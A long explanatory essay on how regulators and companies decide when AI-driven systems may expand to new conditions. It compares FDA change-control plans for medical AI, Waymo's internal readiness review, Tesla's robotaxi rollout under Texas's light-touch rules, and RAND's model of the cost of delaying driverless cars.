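The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily requires a new application when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for learned software, which makers can often improve by retraining it on more data. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan", and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI.

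A company that makes software to check chest X-rays for pneumonia might have tested it on images from two brands of X-ray machine and expect to add a third later. In its first application to the FDA, the company describes that change precisely and sets out a protocol for it: how it will collect and label the new images, retrain the network, and keep test images separate, and what result permits release. It also assesses the risks of the change, including that training on the third brand could make the software worse on the first two. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and can refuse it or ask for a narrower one.

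Suppose the plan lets the maker release an update only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of pneumonia cases detected is at least 85%. If the retrained software finds 360 of 400 cases, or 90%, the lower end is about 87% and the maker can release it. If it finds 90 of 100 cases, also 90%, the lower end is about 84% and the update fails. The maker cannot then lower the pass mark, because the FDA approved it before anyone knew the result. An update that passes needs no new application, though the maker must keep records and tell users what has changed. A change outside the plan goes through the ordinary process.

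The FDA authorised a device with such a plan before the 2022 law. In February 2020 it approved Caption Guidance, software that guides people without ultrasound training to take usable pictures of the heart. In a trial, eight nurses used it to scan 240 patients, and in nearly 99% of cases cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

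A plan can widen the conditions in which a device works, for example by adding a third brand of X-ray machine. The FDA's guidance requires changes to stay within the device's intended use and generally does not let a plan alter the patients or diseases for which the device is approved. A maker may plan to retrain its software to work better for a group that the approval already includes. If the approval covers only adults in hospital, adding children or moving the software into patients' homes would normally require a new application. The plans therefore exclude many of the medical changes most similar to letting a driverless taxi operate in winter for the first time.

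### Approving a procedure for driverless cars

A road authority could still approve a procedure for some expansions. If a company wanted to enter many cities, as Waymo did in California, the authority could approve a change plan in advance that sets the tests for each city, the results that permit driverless rides and the number of cars at the start. The company could then open each city once its cars passed the tests there, without a separate review. Snow would need its own application because it is a new kind of condition.

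An error in an approved procedure can spread further than an error in a single decision. If the tests cannot reveal a weakness on steep streets, the taxis may pass in every hilly city on the list. An authority that reviewed each city separately might notice the problem after the first few crashes. A change plan would therefore need a rule that suspends all expansion when crashes exceed a stated level.

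Pass marks are also harder to set for cars. A few hundred X-rays with confirmed diagnoses can show directly how often software misses pneumonia, and its maker can run the same kind of test on every new version. Serious crashes are too rare to measure with a test of that size. Recorded traffic is also a less realistic test than stored X-rays, because other road users react to the car. If a new version of the software brakes earlier, the cyclist behind may swerve, and a recording made with the old version cannot capture that reaction.

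The street is also a more open environment. An X-ray machine produces one kind of image, usually with a trained operator present, and a landing aid detects runways with largely standard markings. A self-driving taxi may meet a fallen tree, a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a child on a sledge. A plan can therefore list every permitted change and still omit a situation in which one of those changes is dangerous.

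If a company released new software every two weeks, a test fleet that needed 25 days to complete California's required miles would finish with a different version from the one it started with. The miles would then be weaker evidence about the cars that carry passengers, unless the company could show that the updates had not affected driving in the new conditions.

Repeated testing also makes a lucky pass more likely. X-ray software whose true detection rate is exactly at the 85% pass mark has about a 2.5% chance of passing the test described above. If a company tests 20 such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. An authority that approves a procedure for cars would therefore have to limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark after each failure. It would also have to specify which software changes require testing to start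 again.

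## The case for expansion on the developer's own evidence

Supporters of this position agree that the desert taxi needs evidence from snowy streets before it carries passengers there, but they would let its developer decide when that evidence is good enough. The developer has its trip recordings, the simulator, the results from earlier software versions, and engineers who know which of those results to distrust. An official who reads only a description of this material, as California's officials do, is unlikely to judge it better than the people who produced it.

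They also want the speed of expansion to depend on the evidence. A developer may need a few weeks to learn enough about a suburb whose streets and weather resemble those it already serves, and several winters to learn enough about snow. A fixed minimum of 25,000 test miles would be the same for both. It can delay an easy expansion, and it may even hurry a hard one, because a company that has driven the miles and received its permit can point to official approval when its own engineers still have doubts. Software also changes while officials review an application. A company that released a new version every two weeks would release 19 in 266 days, the time between Waymo's two approvals for its larger California domain.

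Colorado comes close to the arrangement these supporters want. Denver's transport department told CBS News that Waymo could operate in the state if it followed traffic laws, and that the department had no further role in regulating how the cars drive on city streets. The decision to carry passengers in Denver was therefore largely Waymo's.

This arrangement needs a developer willing to refuse itself permission to expand. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer, Waymo, tries to do this. They do not argue against regulation, and they hope their criteria will inform future rules.

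### Waymo's readiness review

Waymo holds a readiness review before it releases a new configuration, meaning a specific combination of software version, hardware version, vehicle and use, such as ride-hailing. The reviewers also consider the operating domain, the cities and the fleet size. New software therefore goes through the same review as a new kind of weather, whereas California does not put the two through the same review.

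The review has twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three groups.

| What the reviewers examine | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Hazards and requirements | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; high-severity scenarios; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; traffic rules; impeded progress |
| Handling of known problems | Severity of software bugs; risk management; monitoring of cars in service |

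For system safety, engineers list what could go wrong through breakdowns, misjudgements, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse. They estimate how likely each cause is and the worst harm it could plausibly do, then reduce any risk that exceeds a target. "Impeded progress" covers cars that stop where they should not or need someone to retrieve them, and the resulting delays to other vehicles. San Diego's transit agency had raised the same concern.

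Some criteria assess the engineering work as much as the driving. For system safety, for instance, reviewers ask what share of the planned analyses the engineers have finished, and how thoroughly. A company can finish every planned analysis without having planned one for black ice, so a decision to expand depends heavily on the driving criteria.

### Three tests of the driving

In the collision-avoidance tests, engineers simulate another road user creating a conflict and compare how Waymo's system responds with how a reference driver would. Waymo's reference model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. That is a stricter standard than the average motorist, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

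Each scenario counts for or against the system according to whether the system crashes and how badly someone is likely to be hurt. Engineers then score the scenarios in groups. As a made-up example, suppose a group contains 200 conflicts on snow. The taxi avoids 12 crashes that the reference driver has, but crashes in 5 conflicts where the reference driver doesn't, for a total of 7 fewer crashes. If all 5 of those extra crashes involved cyclists, a good overall score would hide a serious weakness. Waymo therefore separates conflicts with other vehicles from conflicts with people on foot or on two wheels, and sets different minimum scores for different groups.

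These tests start with somebody else's mistake, so they don't cover conflicts the taxi causes itself, such as when it takes a bend too fast and slides into the opposite lane. The reviewers have to find that weakness by other means.

Waymo predicts its collision rate per million miles for each level of severity and compares it with the rate for human drivers. Serious crashes are too rare for engineers to rely only on counting them, so they also include near misses and use simulation to estimate what else could have happened. For example, if a safety driver braked to avoid a parked van, engineers can simulate the same moment without the braking.

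Suppose the desert taxi has driven 500,000 test miles on snow, with one crash and eight such interventions. If the simulator estimates a 25% chance that each intervention prevented a crash, the eight add two expected crashes. The predicted rate is 3 crashes in 500,000 miles, or 6 per million. If careful human drivers have 8 per million on snow, the taxi passes. But if the simulator overestimates the car's grip and the true chance is 50%, the rate is 10 per million and the taxi should fail.

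The choice of human benchmark matters just as much. The same taxi would fail against a rate of 4 per million for human drivers in all weather, even with the more favourable simulation. Favarò and colleagues call for an "appropriately adjusted" benchmark, so that the two rates cover comparable driving. The reviewers also consider how confident they are in the difference between the rates, whether the new release is better than earlier ones, and how the system behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

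The high-severity assessment covers crashes that could kill or badly injure someone, even if they contribute little to the overall rate. Engineers list foreseeable situations with a high potential for injury, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a snowbank on a fast road, and check how the system performs in them. Depending on the context, they test it both when it starts the conflict and when it has to respond.

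They also estimate how much the catalogue is missing, partly from how often they find new entries. If the snow-testing team found 40 new situations in its first 100,000 miles, 10 in the next 100,000 and 2 in the 100,000 after that, the decline would suggest that few remained. But the count would also fall if the cars kept driving the same streets in the same light snow, and it would then not indicate how many new situations they would meet in freezing rain.

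### Who approves a release

Three tiers of people at Waymo decide whether a release is ready. A specialist owns and runs each method, proposes its targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A safety board makes the final decision and is accountable for the whole process.

The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder for a company to lower them after a disappointing result. A change-control plan does the same for a medical device, but the FDA knows the targets in that plan, while Waymo can keep its own inside the company.

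A separate team writes the safety case, documenting the review and looking for flaws in its reasoning. The team's leaders are certified safety experts who did not develop or run the methods. The owners of the methods check that the team has described their work correctly, and another internal reviewer checks the safety case for bias.

### Approval by degrees

A permit usually either allows a change or forbids it, but Waymo's board can also decide how much of a change to allow. Favarò and colleagues describe four ways it can do this.

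The board can exclude a condition from a release. For example, if the reviewers trust the system in light fog but are less sure about thick fog, the board can approve the release only for light fog. It can also release the software in phases, to part of the fleet and one area at a time, while staff check whether the cars perform as the review predicted.

A third control is a cap on the miles that the fleet may drive. Suppose the reviewers expect two injury crashes per million miles in dense fog but cannot rule out ten. Over 100,000 foggy miles, they would expect 0.2 crashes at the lower rate and one at the higher rate. Over five million miles, they would expect 10 and 50. A cap limits how many people a mistaken approval can hurt, but it does not reduce the risk to a pedestrian who crosses in front of one of the cars. It suits a system that is probably safe enough but whose risk is uncertain,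 and cannot justify approving one that the reviewers expect to be worse than a careful driver.

The board can also spread the miles unevenly among cities. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities with different rainfall that both fall within a domain allowing rain up to a certain intensity. Suppose the fleet will drive a million miles, and 1% of miles in the drier city and 10% in the wetter one are in heavy rain. An equal split gives 55,000 miles in heavy rain. Assigning 80% of the miles to the drier city cuts that to 28,000, so the company can learn about heavy rain with about half the exposure.

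The last two controls govern how often the cars meet each condition, which California's list of changes leaves out. Waymo can limit the size of the fleet and its exposure to difficult weather, and it can raise those limits without telling anyone unless the law requires disclosure.

### From city streets to motorways and snow

Waymo built its service on city streets and has added motorways much more slowly and selectively. By November 2026, it had allowed public motorway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Favarò and colleagues use motorways as an example of an expansion for which the company also reviews its operations and incident handling. A taxi that stops in a motorway lane needs help more urgently than one that stops on a side street.

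Waymo can expand quickly where conditions are familiar. In October 2026 it set out to add nearly 250 square miles to its service in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo took about a year to go from mapping Denver to offering public rides there. It began mapping the streets and recording driving patterns in September 2025, and planned to test next in autonomous mode with a driver on board, according to Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025). By August 2026 the cars had been giving rides to employees for more than a month and often drove with nobody inside, Chuang reported. Public service began on 1 September with dozens of cars across 60 square miles, and Waymo admitted riders gradually from a list of tens of thousands, according to The Colorado Sun.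 The small fleet and limited area were the kind of controls Favarò and colleagues describe.

Denver had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, as Metzger reported in the Denver newspaper Westword, so the test cars had few chances to practise on snow and ice, the conditions that made Denver new. Waymo replied, in Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, that its taxis had years of experience with snow and that data from snowier cities would prepare the whole fleet. Waymo (2025) had listed Michigan's Upper Peninsula, California's Sierra Nevada and upstate New York as places where it tested in heavier snow. At the time of that November 2025 post, it was still validating its newest system for snow and ice.

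A regulator that required one winter of testing might have counted the dry winter. A developer that based its schedule on evidence had two sound choices. It could gather snow evidence elsewhere and show that it applied to Denver, or it could open the service and keep the cars off the road when it snowed.

Waymo did not say at the opening whether the cars would drive in snow, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Denver gets roughly 56 inches of snow in a typical year, while Nashville, previously the company's coldest city, gets less than five. Waymo has said that its vehicles stop safely when conditions become too bad. Its California statement, from August 2026, the month before the Denver launch, excludes widespread snow and ice. That statement applies only in California but concerns the same company's technology.

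The Denver launch therefore doesn't show that Waymo has expanded its operating domain to include snow, even though the city is snowy. If the taxis stop running whenever it snows, their weather limits in Denver may be no wider than in Phoenix. The length of the preparations is also weak evidence that snow determined the schedule, because San Diego and Tampa, which required no preparation for snow, opened at the same time.

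Snow testing may become easier now that Waymo operates in more northern cities. Kast and Grainer (2026) reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* that Waymo began driving there without anyone at the wheel in October 2026.

### What outsiders cannot check

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. Their high-severity criterion gives the frequency at which a type of scenario becomes a priority as "X%". They say that Waymo compares its predicted crash rate with that of human drivers, but not how large an advantage the board requires or how certain the board must be of it. Two companies could adopt all twelve criteria even if one required half the human crash rate and the other accepted a rate slightly above the human one.

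They reply that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks together, after settling which measures to use, and that other Waymo publications explain how the company sets some of its targets. This is a fair reason not to propose one number for everybody, but a weaker reason for Waymo to withhold its own targets, since it could publish those for a past release without waiting for its rivals to agree.

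The people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants to expand. Waymo separates those who write the safety case from those who run the tests, which should catch some errors that specialists would overlook in their own work. But everyone involved relies on much of the same data. If the simulator overestimates grip on snow, the method's owner, the committee and the board may all accept the same wrong crash rate. An official with access to the raw data and a different simulator would have a better chance of finding the error, though California's rules do not guarantee that officials will have these.

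The third difficulty is that the board has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues argue that no single method covers every risk, so reviewers have to consider the results together, and that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one total. If a safe release had a 95% chance of passing each of twelve independent tests, a rule requiring it to pass them all would reject it 46% of the time, because 0.95¹² is about 0.54. This supports considering the results together, since a board that can investigate a marginal result and overrule it will reject fewer safe releases.

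The same freedom lets a board excuse a result that should have stopped the release. Favarò and colleagues point out that a single event can block a deployment or restrict one already under way, and that both have happened at Waymo. But without the targets and results, outsiders cannot tell how often the board has overruled a poor result or whether it was right to.

Waymo could make its judgement easier to test without giving up the decision to expand. Its staff already compare how each release performs on the road with the prediction used to approve it. If the company published the prediction when it expanded and the outcome a year later, outsiders could see whether its reviewers tended to be too optimistic, particularly in new conditions.

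The company's return to motorways lets outsiders partly assess its judgement. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused motorway rides in May 2026 after its cars had entered construction zones, recalled the software, and resumed later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from the state's motorways, citing repeated incursions that earlier corrections had not stopped.

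ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo told the Associated Press the construction-zone encounters involved no collisions or injuries. Waymo responded cautiously, also suspending motorway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply, and continuing to test with specialists at the wheel. But the company had earlier decided that its cars were ready to return, and the department found the same kind of failure within months. Official approval had not prevented the problem either, since Waymo's approved domain in California included all road types. The department, rather than Waymo, will now decide when to lift the restriction, and will do so only when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work.

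Lawmakers who trust developers also have to trust those with less elaborate reviews than Waymo's. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks for long motorway routes, has published the framework of its safety case. It divides the claim that a vehicle is acceptably safe into five parts: the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and made by a trustworthy company. Waymo's safety case instead has a branch for each of its twelve criteria. Anyone comparing the two would have to work out which of Waymo's tests correspond to Aurora's claim of proficiency, and would still need the results. Favarò and colleagues also mention that Gatik, another truck developer, has committed to validation of its safety determination. Colorado's approach, as Denver's transport department describes it, would not require the next company to do the same.

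## The case for expanding first and correcting later

A company that expands first would start operating in the northern city without the evidence from snowy streets that official approval, or a review like Waymo's, would require.

### Why a company might not wait

A person who passes a driving test in Phoenix may drive in Denver the following January without taking another. Most people assume that a competent driver will adapt. Those who would expand first make the same assumption about a learned driving system, as long as its training was varied enough. They argue that training on thousands of towns already covers most kinds of junction, cyclist and roadworks, so the next town should contain little that is new to the system. Tesla, the electric-car maker, relies on this idea more than any other large company, and trains its software on video from customers' cars all over the country. If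 the idea is right, requiring proof for each city makes little sense, because driving conditions differ less between Austin and San Antonio than between a dry afternoon and a rainy night in Austin.

A state examiner watches each new driver before issuing a licence, so the comparison with human licensing supports replacing a hundred local tests with one general test, but not dropping tests altogether. Licensed drivers from Phoenix also may not do well on their first icy road.

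Some faults are also so rare that a test programme will probably miss them. Suppose a certain arrangement of roadworks confuses the taxi, which meets it on average once every 500,000 miles. A test fleet that drives California's minimum of 25,000 miles has about a 5% chance of meeting it. A commercial fleet that drives 500,000 miles a week has a 63% chance of meeting it in the first week. Every car has the fault because they share software, but engineers can then correct it in all of them. A human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

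However, when the fault first appears in a taxi in public service, passengers and passers-by are exposed to it. A developer can also collect many of the same miles with a person at the wheel. Tesla's customers, who supervise their cars' driving, cover far more miles than any test fleet. Driverless miles still add information, because a supervising driver often brakes before anyone can see whether the car would have coped. Simulation can recover part of that information, as in Waymo's crash predictions.

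Supporters also point out that human drivers go on killing people while a company gathers evidence. Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation, wrote in *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015) that relying on human drivers longer than necessary "is just too risky". Her later work quantified the idea. Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* (2018) used the same argument against a call to slow the technology down, and attributed that call to a "precautionary principle" mindset.

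These arguments depend on one another. Delaying expansion leads to more deaths only if the cars are safer than the drivers they would replace. In a new city, the belief that they are safer is based on the system's general ability, and if that belief is wrong, limiting the harm depends on finding and correcting the fault quickly.

### What American law requires beforehand

Under self-certification, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, does not approve car models before sale, but it can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. Federal safety standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, not how well an automated system drives.

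Self-certification still applied in September 2026, when Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, into service. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla notified the agency that it had certified the cars and planned to add more vehicles and locations. The agency began examining the data behind the certification on the day the service began, but Tesla did not have to wait for the result.

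The states decide whether a car may carry passengers without a driver. Texas used to require no permit, but a 2025 law created an authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles that became compulsory on 28 May 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The applicant states in writing that its vehicles are registered and insured, comply with federal law, have a recording device, can obey traffic law, and can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It also certifies that it has given the state a plan telling firefighters, police and ambulance crews how to deal with the vehicles.

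Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the department "shall approve" a complete application. The authorisation is free, never expires and covers the whole state. The applicant does not have to name a city, a top speed or a weather limit, so it has nothing to amend when it adds a city or changes either limit.

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval of first driverless service** | Department must be satisfied that there is no unreasonable risk | Department must approve a complete application |
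| **Test miles for ordinary cars** | 50,000 with a safety driver and 50,000 without | None |
| **Adding a city or light snow** | Amended permit, updated safety case and 25,000 test miles | No new authorisation |
| **Role of local authorities** | They receive notice | They may not regulate the service |

Texas's approval process is therefore close to self-certification, because an official signs the approval based on what the applicant has written about itself.

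The department's main powers apply after it has authorised a company. It can act if a vehicle is unsafe and has caused serious injury or is likely to. It must first send the company its evidence and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem. If the company certifies that it has done so, it keeps its authorisation. If the department decides to suspend the authorisation, the company can ask for a review, which can delay the suspension by up to 20 days. The department cannot suspend an authorisation immediately because a car drives dangerously, though it can if the company fails to update its paperwork.

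Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) also announced a public complaint process for serious safety concerns. The department says it is unlikely to act on complaints that do not involve a risk of serious injury or death. A pattern of minor mistakes, which might be the first sign of a dangerous weakness, could therefore go unexamined.

Florida's 2019 law allows a fully autonomous vehicle to operate with nobody aboard if it meets federal standards, can reach a minimal risk condition and has the required insurance. The company does not have to prove the system's safety to a state official first.

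### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla opened its taxi service, Robotaxi, in Austin in June 2025. It used 10 to 12 Model Y cars with human monitors aboard, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Motorhead (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, that the company began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. That was four months before Texas began enforcing its authorisation rule.

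The service then spread through Texas and Florida. Orlando and Tampa opened in late July, and Fort Worth became the seventh city without monitors on 2 November, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. San Antonio followed a week later. Its service area of about 275 square miles was the largest Tesla had opened in one step and slightly larger than the 272 square miles Austin had reached after 17 months, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi服务拓展至圣安东尼奥，服务区域约275平方英里* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界. By comparison, Waymo had begun in Denver with 60 square miles.

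Tesla also changed the vehicle, sending dozens of Cybercabs onto the streets of Austin on 3 September, according to the Associated Press report in NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). By 19 November, Cybercabs were also in Dallas, and the company served riders in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. At the start of December, Tesla expanded service to Austin's northern suburbs and announced that Cybercabs would begin service in Miami on 10 December. The fleet had grown to more than 1,300 vehicles, according to an independent tracking site.

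In Texas, Tesla can remove the driver from its taxis once its own staff think the cars are ready. In California it must also satisfy state regulators, so its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still have drivers aboard.

Tesla's record is the closest large example of expanding first, though an imperfect one. The company started with very few cars, kept monitors aboard for seven months and limited the hours of service. In many of these cities, its customers had already been driving with the supervised version of its software, which provided evidence from the new streets, although with a person watching the road. Tesla may have examined such evidence closely before each opening, but outsiders cannot tell because it has not published a safety case for the service, the tests a city must pass, or the results that led it to remove the monitors.

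### Tesla's account of its safety

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI told investors that the company's driverless fleet had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The total had passed one million miles by 3 September, according to James (2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

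Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October. According to a summary on the Chinese site DoNews, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the report covered about 3.1 million miles up to 18 October, with no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

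If those figures are right, they are good evidence about injuries, because a fleet with the human injury crash rate would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having none when nine were expected. They provide almost no evidence about deaths. Americans have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so an average human driver would probably have killed nobody in 3.1 million miles either.

However, federal crash reports do not seem to match Tesla's account. Motorhead counted 24 crashes of driverless Tesla taxis in them through September, including one that put someone in hospital. There were three a month from May to July, so Tesla must not have counted some reported crashes as "notable" in its July statement. Its report of no injuries is harder to reconcile with the hospital case. Tesla may define an injury crash differently or leave out some kinds of crash, but the two accounts cannot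 both be complete if they use the same definition. Even with one injury crash instead of none, a fleet with the human rate would have had only about one chance in 800 of having so few, so the discrepancy affects trust in Tesla's report more than it affects the comparison with human drivers.

The same newsletter describes the crashes as surging, from three a month to nine in August and six in September. The fleet was also growing quickly. Tesla's cars had driven somewhat more than 380,000 driverless miles by late July and nearly two million by the end of September. They crashed roughly once per 50,000 miles before August and once per 100,000 miles in August and September. Crashes per mile therefore seem to have fallen, as people who expect the cars to learn in service would predict. With only 24 crashes, the improvement could also be due to chance.

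Comparisons with human drivers depend heavily on which crashes people count. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reported a Bloomberg analysis of 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, mostly from the period with monitors aboard. That is one crash per 57,000 miles, compared with Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers of one minor collision per 229,000 miles. But companies must report even slight bumps involving automated cars to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report theirs. Tesla cites a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage never reach the police. The fourfold difference is therefore probably too large, by an unknown amount.

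Remote drivers make the record harder to interpret. A person was steering the taxi remotely in five of the crashes that Motorhead examined, three of which happened after the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the taxi had stopped or could not continue by itself. These crashes show that some trips recorded as driverless needed a human driver to finish them, although they do not show the software driving badly.

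Tesla has much more evidence from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the version its customers use. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* reports the company's figures of one major collision per 2.9 million miles, compared with one per 505,000 for the average American driver. Tesla sensibly counts a collision if the system was active within the five seconds before impact, so a last-second handover does not remove a crash from the total. But the rate measures the software and an attentive person together, so it is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

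"Major" here means that an airbag or similar restraint was activated. Tesla declined to publish injury rates for these cars because it collects the data automatically, and it called airbags "a reliable proxy for collision severity" (quoted in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). The proxy works better for people inside cars than outside them, since a car can badly hurt a cyclist without setting off an airbag. The Robotaxi report's separate count of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists is an improvement.

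Tesla now publishes driverless mileage every week, while Waymo's figures appear about three months after each quarter ends (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla therefore reports sooner, but Waymo has published far more about how it decides what its cars may do next. Someone deciding whether to allow an expansion needs that information more than prompt mileage figures.

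### RAND's model of the cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, is the best-known attempt to measure the harm caused by delay. It compares a policy that allows driverless cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

A simplified version of the arithmetic shows where the results come from. Let D be the number of people who would die in a year if humans drove every mile, s the share of miles that driverless cars drive instead, and q their death rate relative to the human one. The number of lives saved that year is

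D × s × (1 − q).

Human drivers were involved in about 37,000 American road deaths in 2016. If driverless cars covered 1% of all miles and were 10% safer, they would save 37,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 37 lives a year. If they covered 80% of miles and were 90% safer, they would save 37,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 26,640. The first driverless cars therefore save few people directly. Nearly all the benefit comes decades later, when the cars are widespread and much safer, and early introduction matters mainly because it gets them to that point sooner.

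RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios the researchers examined. The full model includes growth in travel, improvements in ordinary cars, the effect of driverless cars on how much people travel, and how far owners can upgrade older vehicles.

| | Introduce early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Year of introduction** | 2020 | 2040 |
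| **Safety at introduction** | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| **Later improvement** | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| **Driverless cars reach 80% of miles** | 2060 | 2070 |
| **Lives saved by 2070** | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, even though people adopt the safer cars faster once they arrive. The early cars also become nearly perfect five years before the late ones go on sale, under the scenario's assumption that driving on public roads makes them better.

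The result held up well across the other scenarios. Over about 15 years, the permissive policy saved more lives than waiting in "nearly all conditions", according to the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, it did so in every combination the researchers tried. Waiting came close only when the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

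That judgement looks less secure for software like Tesla's, which learns from customers who supervise their cars. If such driving provides most of the useful experience, developers can improve their systems quickly without deploying driverless cars, and waiting to remove the driver has smaller drawbacks than in the model.

RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and states that neither he nor the company influenced the work.

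### What the model takes for granted

Every policy that Kalra and Groves compared begins with cars that are already safer than the average human driver, and they asked how much safer the cars should be. When a company expands on the assumption that its cars are safe, people disagree about whether the cars are safer than human drivers at all in the new conditions. A model that assumes they are cannot settle that. If the desert taxi turned out to be 10% worse than human drivers on snow, q would be 1.1, the number of lives saved would be negative, and every extra mile would increase the loss.

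Kalra and Groves (2017) acknowledged in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how quickly automated vehicles will spread or improve. Users supply those numbers, and the model calculates the consequences. Kalra also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a vehicle had reached a given level of safety. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) still found no standard definition of safety for automated vehicles.

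For some systems, data now support the starting assumption. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel by June 2026, and reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than an average human driver would have had over the same distance. That is a reduction of 55 crashes, which implies about three where 58 were expected. When a system with this record enters another warm city with similar streets, the harm from delay is a strong argument for expanding first. The argument is weaker for the same system on ice, because very few of the 271 million miles were driven in those conditions.

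The model's benchmark also matters. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver would meet Kalra and Groves' lowest threshold but could still fail the European test, which compares the car with a competent and careful driver.

A 10% advantage is also easy to lose. Total mileage would rise if cheap taxis led people to travel more, or if the cars drove many extra miles empty between passengers. If driverless cars drove 11% more miles than the human-driven trips they replaced, a 10% lower crash rate would prevent no crashes overall. RAND's model can represent this effect, but slogans about lives saved usually omit it. *Selling AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Tesla once calculated that 900,000 lives a year would be saved if every car in the world were as safe as a Tesla. The calculation assumes that a rate measured on one company's cars would hold across the world's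 roads, weather and traffic.

The model also compares policies for a whole country over half a century, with 20 years between introduction dates, whereas a decision about one city involves months and a small fleet. Suppose a company waits a year before it opens a city where its taxis would have driven five million miles. At the usual American rate, human drivers would cause 0.05 deaths over that distance, which is the most that even a perfect taxi could prevent. At the human rate that Tesla uses, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes. A perfect taxi would prevent all of them, and a taxi that was 10% safer would prevent one or two.

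Supporters can reply that these delays accumulate. If 200 cities waited a year, perfect taxis could have prevented up to 10 deaths and about 2,900 injury crashes in that time. Slow expansion might also reduce the money and experience available to improve the cars. This is a fair argument against a rule that delays everybody by a year, but a weaker one against a few weeks of testing in conditions new to the system.

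### Cars that are worse than human drivers at first

Some versions of the argument do not require the cars to be safer than human drivers at the start. In the 2016 RAND commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra considers allowing cars that are "not quite as safe as human drivers", because early use might improve them quickly enough to save more lives in the end.

The simplified formula shows why this argument is strong. Suppose driverless cars cover 1% of American miles for five years and are 50% more dangerous than human drivers. They would cause 37,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 185 additional deaths a year, or 925 in total. A mature fleet would save 26,640 lives a year. If the early period brought the mature fleet forward by two weeks, it would save more lives than the 925 lost.

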